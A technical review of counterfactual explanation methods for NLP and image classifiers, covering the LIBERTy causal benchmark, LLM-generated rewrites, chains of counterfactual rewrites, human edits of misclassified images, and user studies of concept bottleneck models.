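In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rewrite the texts and used CEBaB's human rewrites as the standard. They compared it with matching, which searches a collection of existing texts for one that resembles the original but has the new value of the concept. With three examples in the prompt, ChatGPT's average error was 0.30, where 0 is perfect. The best matching method scored 0.52, although matching can be up to 1,000 times faster. The most accurate rewriter, with an error of 0.28, was a much smaller model trained on CEBaB's human rewrites, so the test may favor rewriters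 that imitate human editors.

### Texts generated from a causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids human rewrites by using synthetic texts for which every cause is known. A structural causal model, which is a set of equations, computes each concept from its causes and some random noise. A language model then turns the concepts into a text.

One of their datasets consists of interviews with nurses, from which a classifier predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. The nurse's department comes from this equation:

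department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + ε)

Gender is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, race is a code from 0 (African American) to 3, and ε is the noise. The departments are family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatric care (2) and emergency (3). Results below 0 become 0, and results above 3 become 3.

The method produces a text and its counterfactual as follows:

1. It draws the noise and computes all the concepts. It also draws a persona (a few facts about the person) and a template for the text.
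2. GPT-4o writes the text from this material. Random sampling is off, so that the same instructions should always produce the same text.
3. To create the counterfactual, the method changes one concept and recomputes everything that depends on it. The noise, persona and template stay the same.
4. GPT-4o writes a new text from the updated concepts.

In a published example, the nurse is an African American man in psychiatric care. A noise value of 0.8 would place him in that department, since 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. If the nurse is a woman, the sum is 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the counterfactual interview is with a woman in intensive care.

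LIBERTy has three datasets, whose texts average 310 to 350 words:

| Dataset | Type of text | What the classifier predicts | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the candidate, in three levels | 998 |

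The counterfactuals are true only by the rules of this invented world, and Toker and colleagues call them "silver" rather than gold. GPT-4o also writes each text from scratch, so details outside the equations can change. In the nurse example, the man first trained for a higher licence than the one he holds, but the woman did not. In a CV example, only socioeconomic status should change, from low to medium, but the new statement adds that the candidate has led teams and has a "proven track record". If mentioning leadership raises a classifier's score, the benchmark will record this as an effect of socioeconomic status.

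Thirteen people checked samples of the texts. They rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written them in a parallel world. CVs scored lowest, at 4.07, and only 84.7% of the intended concept values were identifiable in them.

### Whether the consequences should change too

Changing the nurse's gender also changed her department. A rewrite could instead make the nurse a woman and leave her in psychiatric care. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of violence:

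| Nurse | Probability of violence |
|---|---|
| Man, psychiatric care | 0.60 |
| Woman, psychiatric care | 0.55 |
| Woman, intensive care | 0.35 |

The direct effect of gender, with the department fixed, is 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05. The total effect, which includes the change of department, is 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25.

The direct effect measures how the classifier responds to the nurse's gender itself. An auditor who suspects that a classifier penalises the word "female" needs this number. The total effect measures how the prediction would differ if this nurse had been a woman, with everything that would have followed from that. It suits someone who wants to know how predictions would differ between men and women in practice, including differences that arise through their jobs.

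In both cases, the causes of the concept should stay fixed. A nurse's age affects both seniority and years of experience, so a rewrite that changes seniority should leave age alone. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of seniority with that of age. In the prompt, Gat and colleagues tell the language model which concepts are common causes (confounders) and must not change. Concepts through which the effect passes (mediators) may change if the researcher wants the total effect, but must stay fixed for the direct effect.

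Changing one concept while holding everything else constant can produce a description of an impossible person. If a rewrite changes a nurse's age from 50 to 25 but keeps 20 years of experience, the text is unrealistic and the classifier's response may be unreliable. Letting the experience change too avoids this. The same problem arises in tabular data, where a higher salary also tends to raise the bank balance.

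The drawback of the total effect is that it depends on more than the classifier. If hospitals assigned departments without regard to gender, the total effect in the example would shrink to −0.05, even with the same classifier. The total effect also relies on a theory of what causes what, which may be wrong. For example, LIBERTy's equations add 0.4 for each step in an arbitrary coding of race, which is not a realistic description of hospitals. Toker and colleagues reply that this does not matter for their purpose, because they are testing explanation methods, not studying nurses.

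### How the explanation methods rank

The correct answer in LIBERTy is always the total effect. Toker and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on five models. They trained three models on the benchmark's texts and used the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, without further training. One explanation method uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite the text. Five use matching, each with a different definition of similarity, and average the effects over the three closest texts. The other two are LEACE, which erases a concept from the embedding, and ConceptShap, which is missing from the table below because it estimates only average effects.

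They score each method by error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance is how far the estimated effect is from the correct one, averaged over three ways of comparing the lists of differences. Order-faithfulness is how often the method ranks two concept changes correctly by the size of their effects. Gat and colleagues had proposed this as a minimum requirement. For example, if an explanation ranks education above volunteering, education should actually have the larger effect.

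A method with a smaller average error can still rank the concepts in the wrong order. Suppose the correct effects on a candidate's score are 0.30 for education and 0.10 for volunteering. A method that estimates 0.60 and 0.20 has an average error of 0.20 but gets the order right. A method that estimates 0.18 and 0.22 has an average error of only 0.12 but gets the order wrong. The first method would be more useful to someone deciding which concept to investigate first.

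For effects on individual texts, the results were:

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by embeddings from a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by identical predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by embeddings from a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
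| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure with LEACE (disease texts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

A perfect method would score 0 and 1, so the best one still gets the order wrong about a quarter of the time. It also had an advantage on one of the five models being explained, a DeBERTa network trained to predict the benchmark's labels, because its embeddings come from another DeBERTa network trained for the same purpose. The method's error was 0.16 for that model but 0.48 for GPT-4o. For Llama 3.1, it was about 0.41, almost the same as with general sentence embeddings (0.42).

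Methods did better at ranking concepts by their average importance across a dataset. The best of the matching methods ordered 78% to 88% of pairs of concepts correctly, depending on the dataset. In three examples that Toker and colleagues examined, it found all three of the most important concepts in one example and two of the three in each of the others.

Rewriting does poorly on LIBERTy, which reverses the ranking on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models both rewrite a text by changing as little as possible, so CEBaB partly measures how well a model imitates human editing. In LIBERTy, the correct answer follows from equations that Gemini has no access to, so it cannot infer that a male nurse in psychiatric care would have been in intensive care as a woman. Matching has an advantage because it uses texts generated from the same equations, in which gender and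 department are already linked.

This explanation does not fit the disease texts, where rewriting had its largest error (0.67, compared with 0.47 for the interviews and 0.52 for the CVs). In that dataset, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom, headache, so there is little for Gemini to get wrong. Its edits may have been too slight to change the predictions. With Llama 3.1, the order-faithfulness of rewriting on these texts was only 0.10, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Having many estimated effects of exactly zero could explain such a low score, since tied effects cannot reproduce an order.

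The choice of prompt made little difference in a test on CVs. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts and chose the one that names both the causes to keep and the consequences that may change. They call it the best, but its error was 0.57, compared with 0.54 for a prompt labelled "Fix All", which also allows causally linked concepts to change despite its name. All four prompts did better than LEACE had on the disease texts, but none came close to the best matching method.

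Toker and colleagues also use LIBERTy to measure how strongly a model responds to each concept, by adding up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. On the nurse interviews, GPT-4o scored 0.59 for gender and 0.30 for age, while Qwen 2.5, which was trained on the benchmark, scored 1.31 and 1.05. The researchers think Llama and GPT-4o respond less to demographic concepts because their developers trained them not to rely on such information.

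The detailed figures only partly support this view. Llama's scores for all seven concepts in the interviews ranged from 0.21 to 0.23, so it responded just as weakly to the nurse's department as to gender. GPT-4o scored 0.72 for race, the highest of the five models. But race also affects the department in LIBERTy's equations, and GPT-4o scored 1.20 for department, so it may have responded to the new department and hardly at all to race. LIBERTy's total effects cannot separate the two responses, but a rewrite that kept the department fixed would help to do so.

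### Chains of rewrites

In CEBaB and LIBERTy, researchers choose the concepts and the causal links between them. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (June 2026), the language model under study proposes the concepts, and an algorithm infers the links. The arrows in the resulting graph are meant to describe how the model gets from the text, through the concepts, to its prediction, whereas LIBERTy's arrows describe how an invented world produces a text.

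The paper illustrates the method with a model that classifies papayas as tasty or not tasty:

1. The starting text is "Today I ate a bright orange, mushy papaya." The dataset labels it "tasty", but the model predicts "not tasty". The method uses the model's label, because the aim is to explain the model.
2. The model proposes softness, colour and origin as concepts that separate its two classes. It then records which classes each concept supports in each text. Here softness supports "not tasty" and colour supports "tasty". Most texts do not mention origin, so the method drops it.
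3. The method selects softness and picks a class at random, in this case "tasty". Since softness does not support that class yet, the model has to rewrite the text so that it does. It writes "Today I ate a bright orange, firm papaya."
4. The model records the concepts again. The method accepts the rewrite if the chosen concept changed as intended and at most one or two others changed. Softness now supports "tasty" and colour is the same, so the new text passes. After a rejection, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts.
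5. The next rewrite starts from the accepted text, which makes the process a chain. Each chain runs for 11 rounds and tries to change every concept once per round, so with two concepts, one original text can lead to 22 new ones.
6. A causal discovery algorithm called σ-CG looks for dependencies among the concepts and predictions in all these texts, and draws them as arrows.

The chains are needed because ordinary texts cover few combinations of concepts. Each concept can support "tasty", "not tasty", both or neither, so two concepts have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. If every mushy papaya in the data were also brown, no algorithm could determine whether softness or colour had affected the prediction. Rewriting an orange, mushy papaya as an orange, firm one helps to separate the two effects.

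The acceptance rule is a compromise between the direct and the total effect. It allows a concept's consequences to change, provided there are only one or two of them. It is also rather loose. In the papaya example, no rewrite could fail this part of the test, because colour is the only other concept and the rule allows one change. With five concepts and two changes allowed, two of the other four can change. The rule also does not count changes outside the list of concepts, such as a new claim about leadership in a CV.

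The researchers tested the method on Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. They used LIBERTy's disease texts, film reviews, and a task of choosing the better of two answers to a question. On the disease texts, all three models proposed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and two of them added fatigue. Each model's concepts therefore matched four or five of the seven symptoms LIBERTy used to generate the texts. None proposed dizziness or headache, but the method keeps at most five concepts.

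For film reviews, the lists differed more. Gemini's included "sincerity" and "focus", while Qwen's included "audience appeal" and "emotional impact". The researchers suggest that the models reason differently, but they ran the concept search only once per model and acknowledge that grouping the texts differently could have led to other concepts.

No correct graph exists for comparison, so they tested whether the concepts with arrows pointing to the prediction were good at predicting it. The table gives the accuracy of a simple statistical model that used these concepts, next to the average for sets of concepts that left out at least one of them:

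| Model | Disease: graph | Disease: other sets | Film reviews: graph | Film reviews: other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 67% | 61% | 80% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 59% | 84% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 56% | 80% | 75% |

The graph's concepts did better every time, by 2 to 5 percentage points on the third task. But some of the other sets have very few concepts, so they would be expected to predict less well. Adding the chains of rewrites to the training data also improved accuracy on average. However, the researchers had expanded the test data in the same way, which favours a statistical model trained on such rewrites.

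The graphs for Gemini and Qwen stopped changing as the chains grew longer. The main text presents this as a general result, but an appendix shows that a few arrows kept changing for gpt-oss-20b. A stable graph can still be wrong, because the same language model proposes the concepts, rewrites the texts and judges its own rewrites. If it changes something besides softness and doesn't detect it, the error enters the data at every step.

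The concept values also overlap with the prediction they are supposed to explain. The method records whether the model rates the papaya's softness as supporting "tasty" or "not tasty", rather than how soft the papaya is. Some of the concepts for film reviews, such as "enjoyment" and "recommendation", nearly restate the label. The fact that these values predict the model's answer is therefore only weak evidence that they caused it. A stronger test would take new texts, change a concept described without reference to the classes, such as firmness, and check whether the prediction changes as the graph implies.

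## How people edit images that a classifier got wrong

Abraham and colleagues judged explanations of text classifiers against people's rewrites. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for images in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*. They wanted to test the common claim that counterfactual algorithms produce explanations people find plausible. They asked people to edit images that a classifier had mislabelled so that it would label them correctly, then ran four counterfactual algorithms on the same images. More than 100 counterfactual methods existed by then, but researchers had tested only about 7% of them on users.

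### The experiment

Delaney and colleagues trained one neural network on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and another on doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas from Google's QuickDraw collection. The networks misclassified 107 test digits and 447 test doodles. The researchers picked 50 of these digits and 30 of these doodles at random.

The participants were 47 computer science students in Dublin. Forty-two edited digits, and five edited doodles as a pilot. For each picture, they were told the correct label and the network's label, then drew or erased with a simple tool. Half of the digit group (21 people) and the whole doodle group were asked for changes that would help the program label the image correctly. The other 21 were told to "make the smallest possible changes needed".

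The four algorithms differ in what they reward besides a new label:

- Min-Edit is the method of Wachter and colleagues, which only keeps the change small.
- CEM-PN is the search for pertinent negatives by Dhurandhar and colleagues, which also rewards plausible images.
- VLK adds a pull towards a prototype, or typical example, of the correct class.
- Revise searches over the codes of an image generator, as CEM-MAF does.

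Delaney and colleagues then measured how far each edited image was from the original and how well it represented the correct class. For the human edits, they used the average of all participants' versions of each picture.

### Larger edits that look more typical

People changed the digits significantly more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did. Asking people to change as little as possible made their edits smaller, but still larger than the algorithms'. Averaging the drawings cannot have caused this result, because the average drawing is never further from the original than the individual drawings are on average.

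The network labelled one doodle of a helicopter "mushroom". Participants added rotor blades, while three of the algorithms made barely visible changes to a few pixels and Revise found no answer. Some doodles were unfinished because the people who drew them had only 20 seconds. When the network mistook an unfinished doodle of a pizza for a mushroom, participants drew the missing parts.

The table shows two of the measures of how well the edited images represent the correct class:

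| | Network's confidence, digits | Network's confidence, doodles | Value as training examples, digits | Value as training examples, doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42.7% | 41.3% |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43.2% | 41.5% |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49.3% | 45.9% |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 45.8% | 49.4% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50.1% | 56.0% |

The confidence figures are averages over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off, and they seem to refer to the correct class. For the other measure, the researchers trained a simple classifier only on the edited images. A score of 100% would mean this classifier did as well as one trained on prototypes.

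The gap in confidence is large. Large edits alone do not explain it, because Revise changed the digits at least as much as people did but had the lowest confidence. The other evidence is more mixed. VLK's digits were almost as good for training as people's, and both VLK and Revise did better than people on a measure of how unusual an image is compared with its neighbours.

People's edits were also the most similar to prototypes of the correct class, judging by how the network would learn from each image. Averaging probably helped, because the average of 42 people's versions of a 5 loses the quirks of each drawing and so may look more typical than most of them.

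### Repairing an image and investigating a model

The task may have encouraged large edits. An algorithm can query the network after every step and stop as soon as the label changes, but the participants had to guess which changes would be enough, so drawing a complete 5 was safer. The image also already showed a 5, so they could correct the label by turning a poor 5 into a better one. Participants asked to turn a well-drawn 3 into a 9 might have made different edits.

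In a later version of the work, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2024) suggest that people and algorithms differ because they have different "explanation goals". A study with another goal fits this idea. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people edited photographs of birds through six menus, each changing one part of the bird, and watched how the prediction and its explanation changed. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and undid each change before trying the next. People who want to find out what a model responds to may therefore prefer small, separate changes, although the menus also made such changes easy.

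The predictions and explanations were mock-ups, so the study provides no evidence about a real classifier. It does suggest that free exploration is hard work. Six menus with two options each allow 64 different birds, and half of the participants found the editing overwhelming.

### Few pixels or few concepts

The helicopter example shows why changing as few concepts as possible matches human edits better than changing as few pixels as possible. Suppose the rotor blades cover 40 pixels, but a scattered change to five pixels also produces the label "helicopter". A search that minimizes pixels would choose the scattered change. If the search minimizes concepts instead, it can add "rotor blades", which counts as one change, but it can't make the scattered change because that doesn't correspond to any concept.

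This is still an inference from a few pictures. Delaney and colleagues did not count the concepts changed in each edit, only five people edited the doodles, and it isn't obvious what the concepts in a handwritten digit are. Limiting an edit to a few concepts also doesn't determine how much each one should change. People drew clearly visible blades, but a search for the smallest change might add only a faint trace of them.

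Methods still reward small changes, as Oueslati and colleagues' 2026 method did. One good reason is Freiesleben's point that a larger edit may include changes that had no effect on the decision. If someone adds rotor blades, a tail and a cockpit, the new label does not show which of them mattered. A method can keep this advantage of small edits by limiting how many concepts it changes, while making each change large enough to see.

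Studies of reader preferences do not settle how large a change should be. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) describes a survey about tabular data. People judging credit decisions tended to prefer counterfactuals with more changes because they seemed more detailed. On a synthetic dataset, a method that makes minimal changes did better, perhaps because it did not alter things people would not want to change, such as anxiety.

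The explanations people prefer may also differ from the ones they learn most from. Kuhl and colleagues compared the closest counterfactuals with more plausible ones in an abstract setting and, according to their paper's title, people learned better from the closest. Delaney and colleagues write in their review that the participants showed no sign of being able to tell the two kinds apart.

### Humanlike but unfaithful

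The human edits, which Delaney and colleagues call "ground truth", show how people would correct a picture, but not how the network classifies it. The participants relied on what they knew about digits and helicopters, and would probably have added rotor blades whichever network had made the mistake.

Suppose a network tells helicopters from mushrooms by how thin the lines in the top half of a doodle are. It would then be true that adding rotor blades changes the label to "helicopter", but adding a few random thin lines would change it too. A reader would wrongly conclude from the edit with blades that the network recognises rotor blades. To check an edit like this, a researcher could add lines of the same thickness that do not form blades and see whether the label still changes.

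A faithful edit can also look wrong to people. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows two counterfactuals for a face labelled "not smiling". One changes the mouth so that the person smiles, and the other makes a watermark more opaque. The paper calls the mouth edit "true" and the watermark edit "false", because only the mouth edit makes the person smile. But if the classifier relies on the watermark, the "false" edit reveals that. People asked to correct the picture would be unlikely to think of that edit, so a method that found it would compare badly with human edits.

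This problem is probably worse for photographs than for the images in the 2022 study, which are 28 by 28 pixels and contain little besides the object. A photograph has a background, lighting and other objects, any of which a classifier may use. Kim, Oh and colleagues put water behind a hippopotamus that a classifier had labelled "rhinoceros", and the classifier then recognised it. Someone asked to correct that label would more likely have edited the animal.

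In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), with data from 1,150 people, participants studied five examples and then predicted a classifier's output for seven new ones. Those who had seen deliberately uninformative explanations did worse than those who had seen none. The experiment did not test concept-based counterfactuals, but it shows why an explanation needs more than a convincing image.

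### Whether people can find a model's faults

The best test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict a model's output or find its faults. Few studies have tested this for concept-based counterfactuals. Akula and colleagues tested prediction in a small study of fault-lines, but most other studies have collected ratings, as Luss and colleagues did for CEM-MAF. Ratings are still common. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, 167 people rated counterfactuals for tabular data.

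*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested counterfactual images and concepts separately. People judged which of five attributes mattered to a network that classified artificial animals. The analysis covers 192 of the 240 participants. They were right 84.5% of the time with counterfactual images and 80.8% with a plain grid of pictures sorted by the network's output, but the difference was not significant. With automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions, they were right 32.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

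The counterfactual images helped people notice that the network used the animal's colour (82.3%, compared with 59.2% for the grid). But they also altered the background slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that the background mattered. Accuracy on the background question was 79.0%, compared with 95.8% for the grid. Images that change one named concept at a time might avoid this mistake, but the experiment did not include any.

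The closest recent evidence comes from studies in which people could override the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, analysed data from 705 people. Of these, 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items. The model used six concepts and was right on eight of the ten. The table shows how often people gave the correct answer:

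| Support from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts, with overrides | 83% | 83% |

The option to override concepts added almost nothing on average, and about a third of the people who had it never used it. When the researchers left those people out, accuracy on the birds rose to 86%. This was better than with the label alone, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The people who remained may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leaving out such people made no difference for emails. But motivation could matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

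Some evidence suggests that seeing a model's concepts helps people resist its mistakes. For emails that the model got wrong, people were right 68% of the time when they saw its concepts and 55% when they saw only its label. For the bird images, people overrode 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had right. These results are about people's own answers and do not show whether they could have predicted the model's.

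In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied 12 people with dermatology expertise, who diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 people who played blackjack with a model's advice. In the dermatology group, people who used overrides were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. Blackjack players agreed with the model more often when they had overridden a concept (86.7% compared with 77.1%), but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Furby and colleagues think this may mean the players trusted the model too much.

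Only 14 of the 93 overrides in the dermatology study and 29 of the 243 in the blackjack study produced a counterfactual by changing the model's prediction. Many overrides were attempts to correct a concept, which could succeed even if the prediction stayed the same. Still, a user who changes concepts by hand may never learn which change would alter the prediction. An algorithm could search for that change, but neither study gave people the result of such a search.

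Studies in which people predict a classifier's output are hard to run on a large scale, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the people with language models. The language model receives a concept-based explanation and tries to predict the classifier's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) extends this work and warns that language models can bypass the explanation, since they may be able to work out the likely label from the input alone. If so, a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation would help a person.
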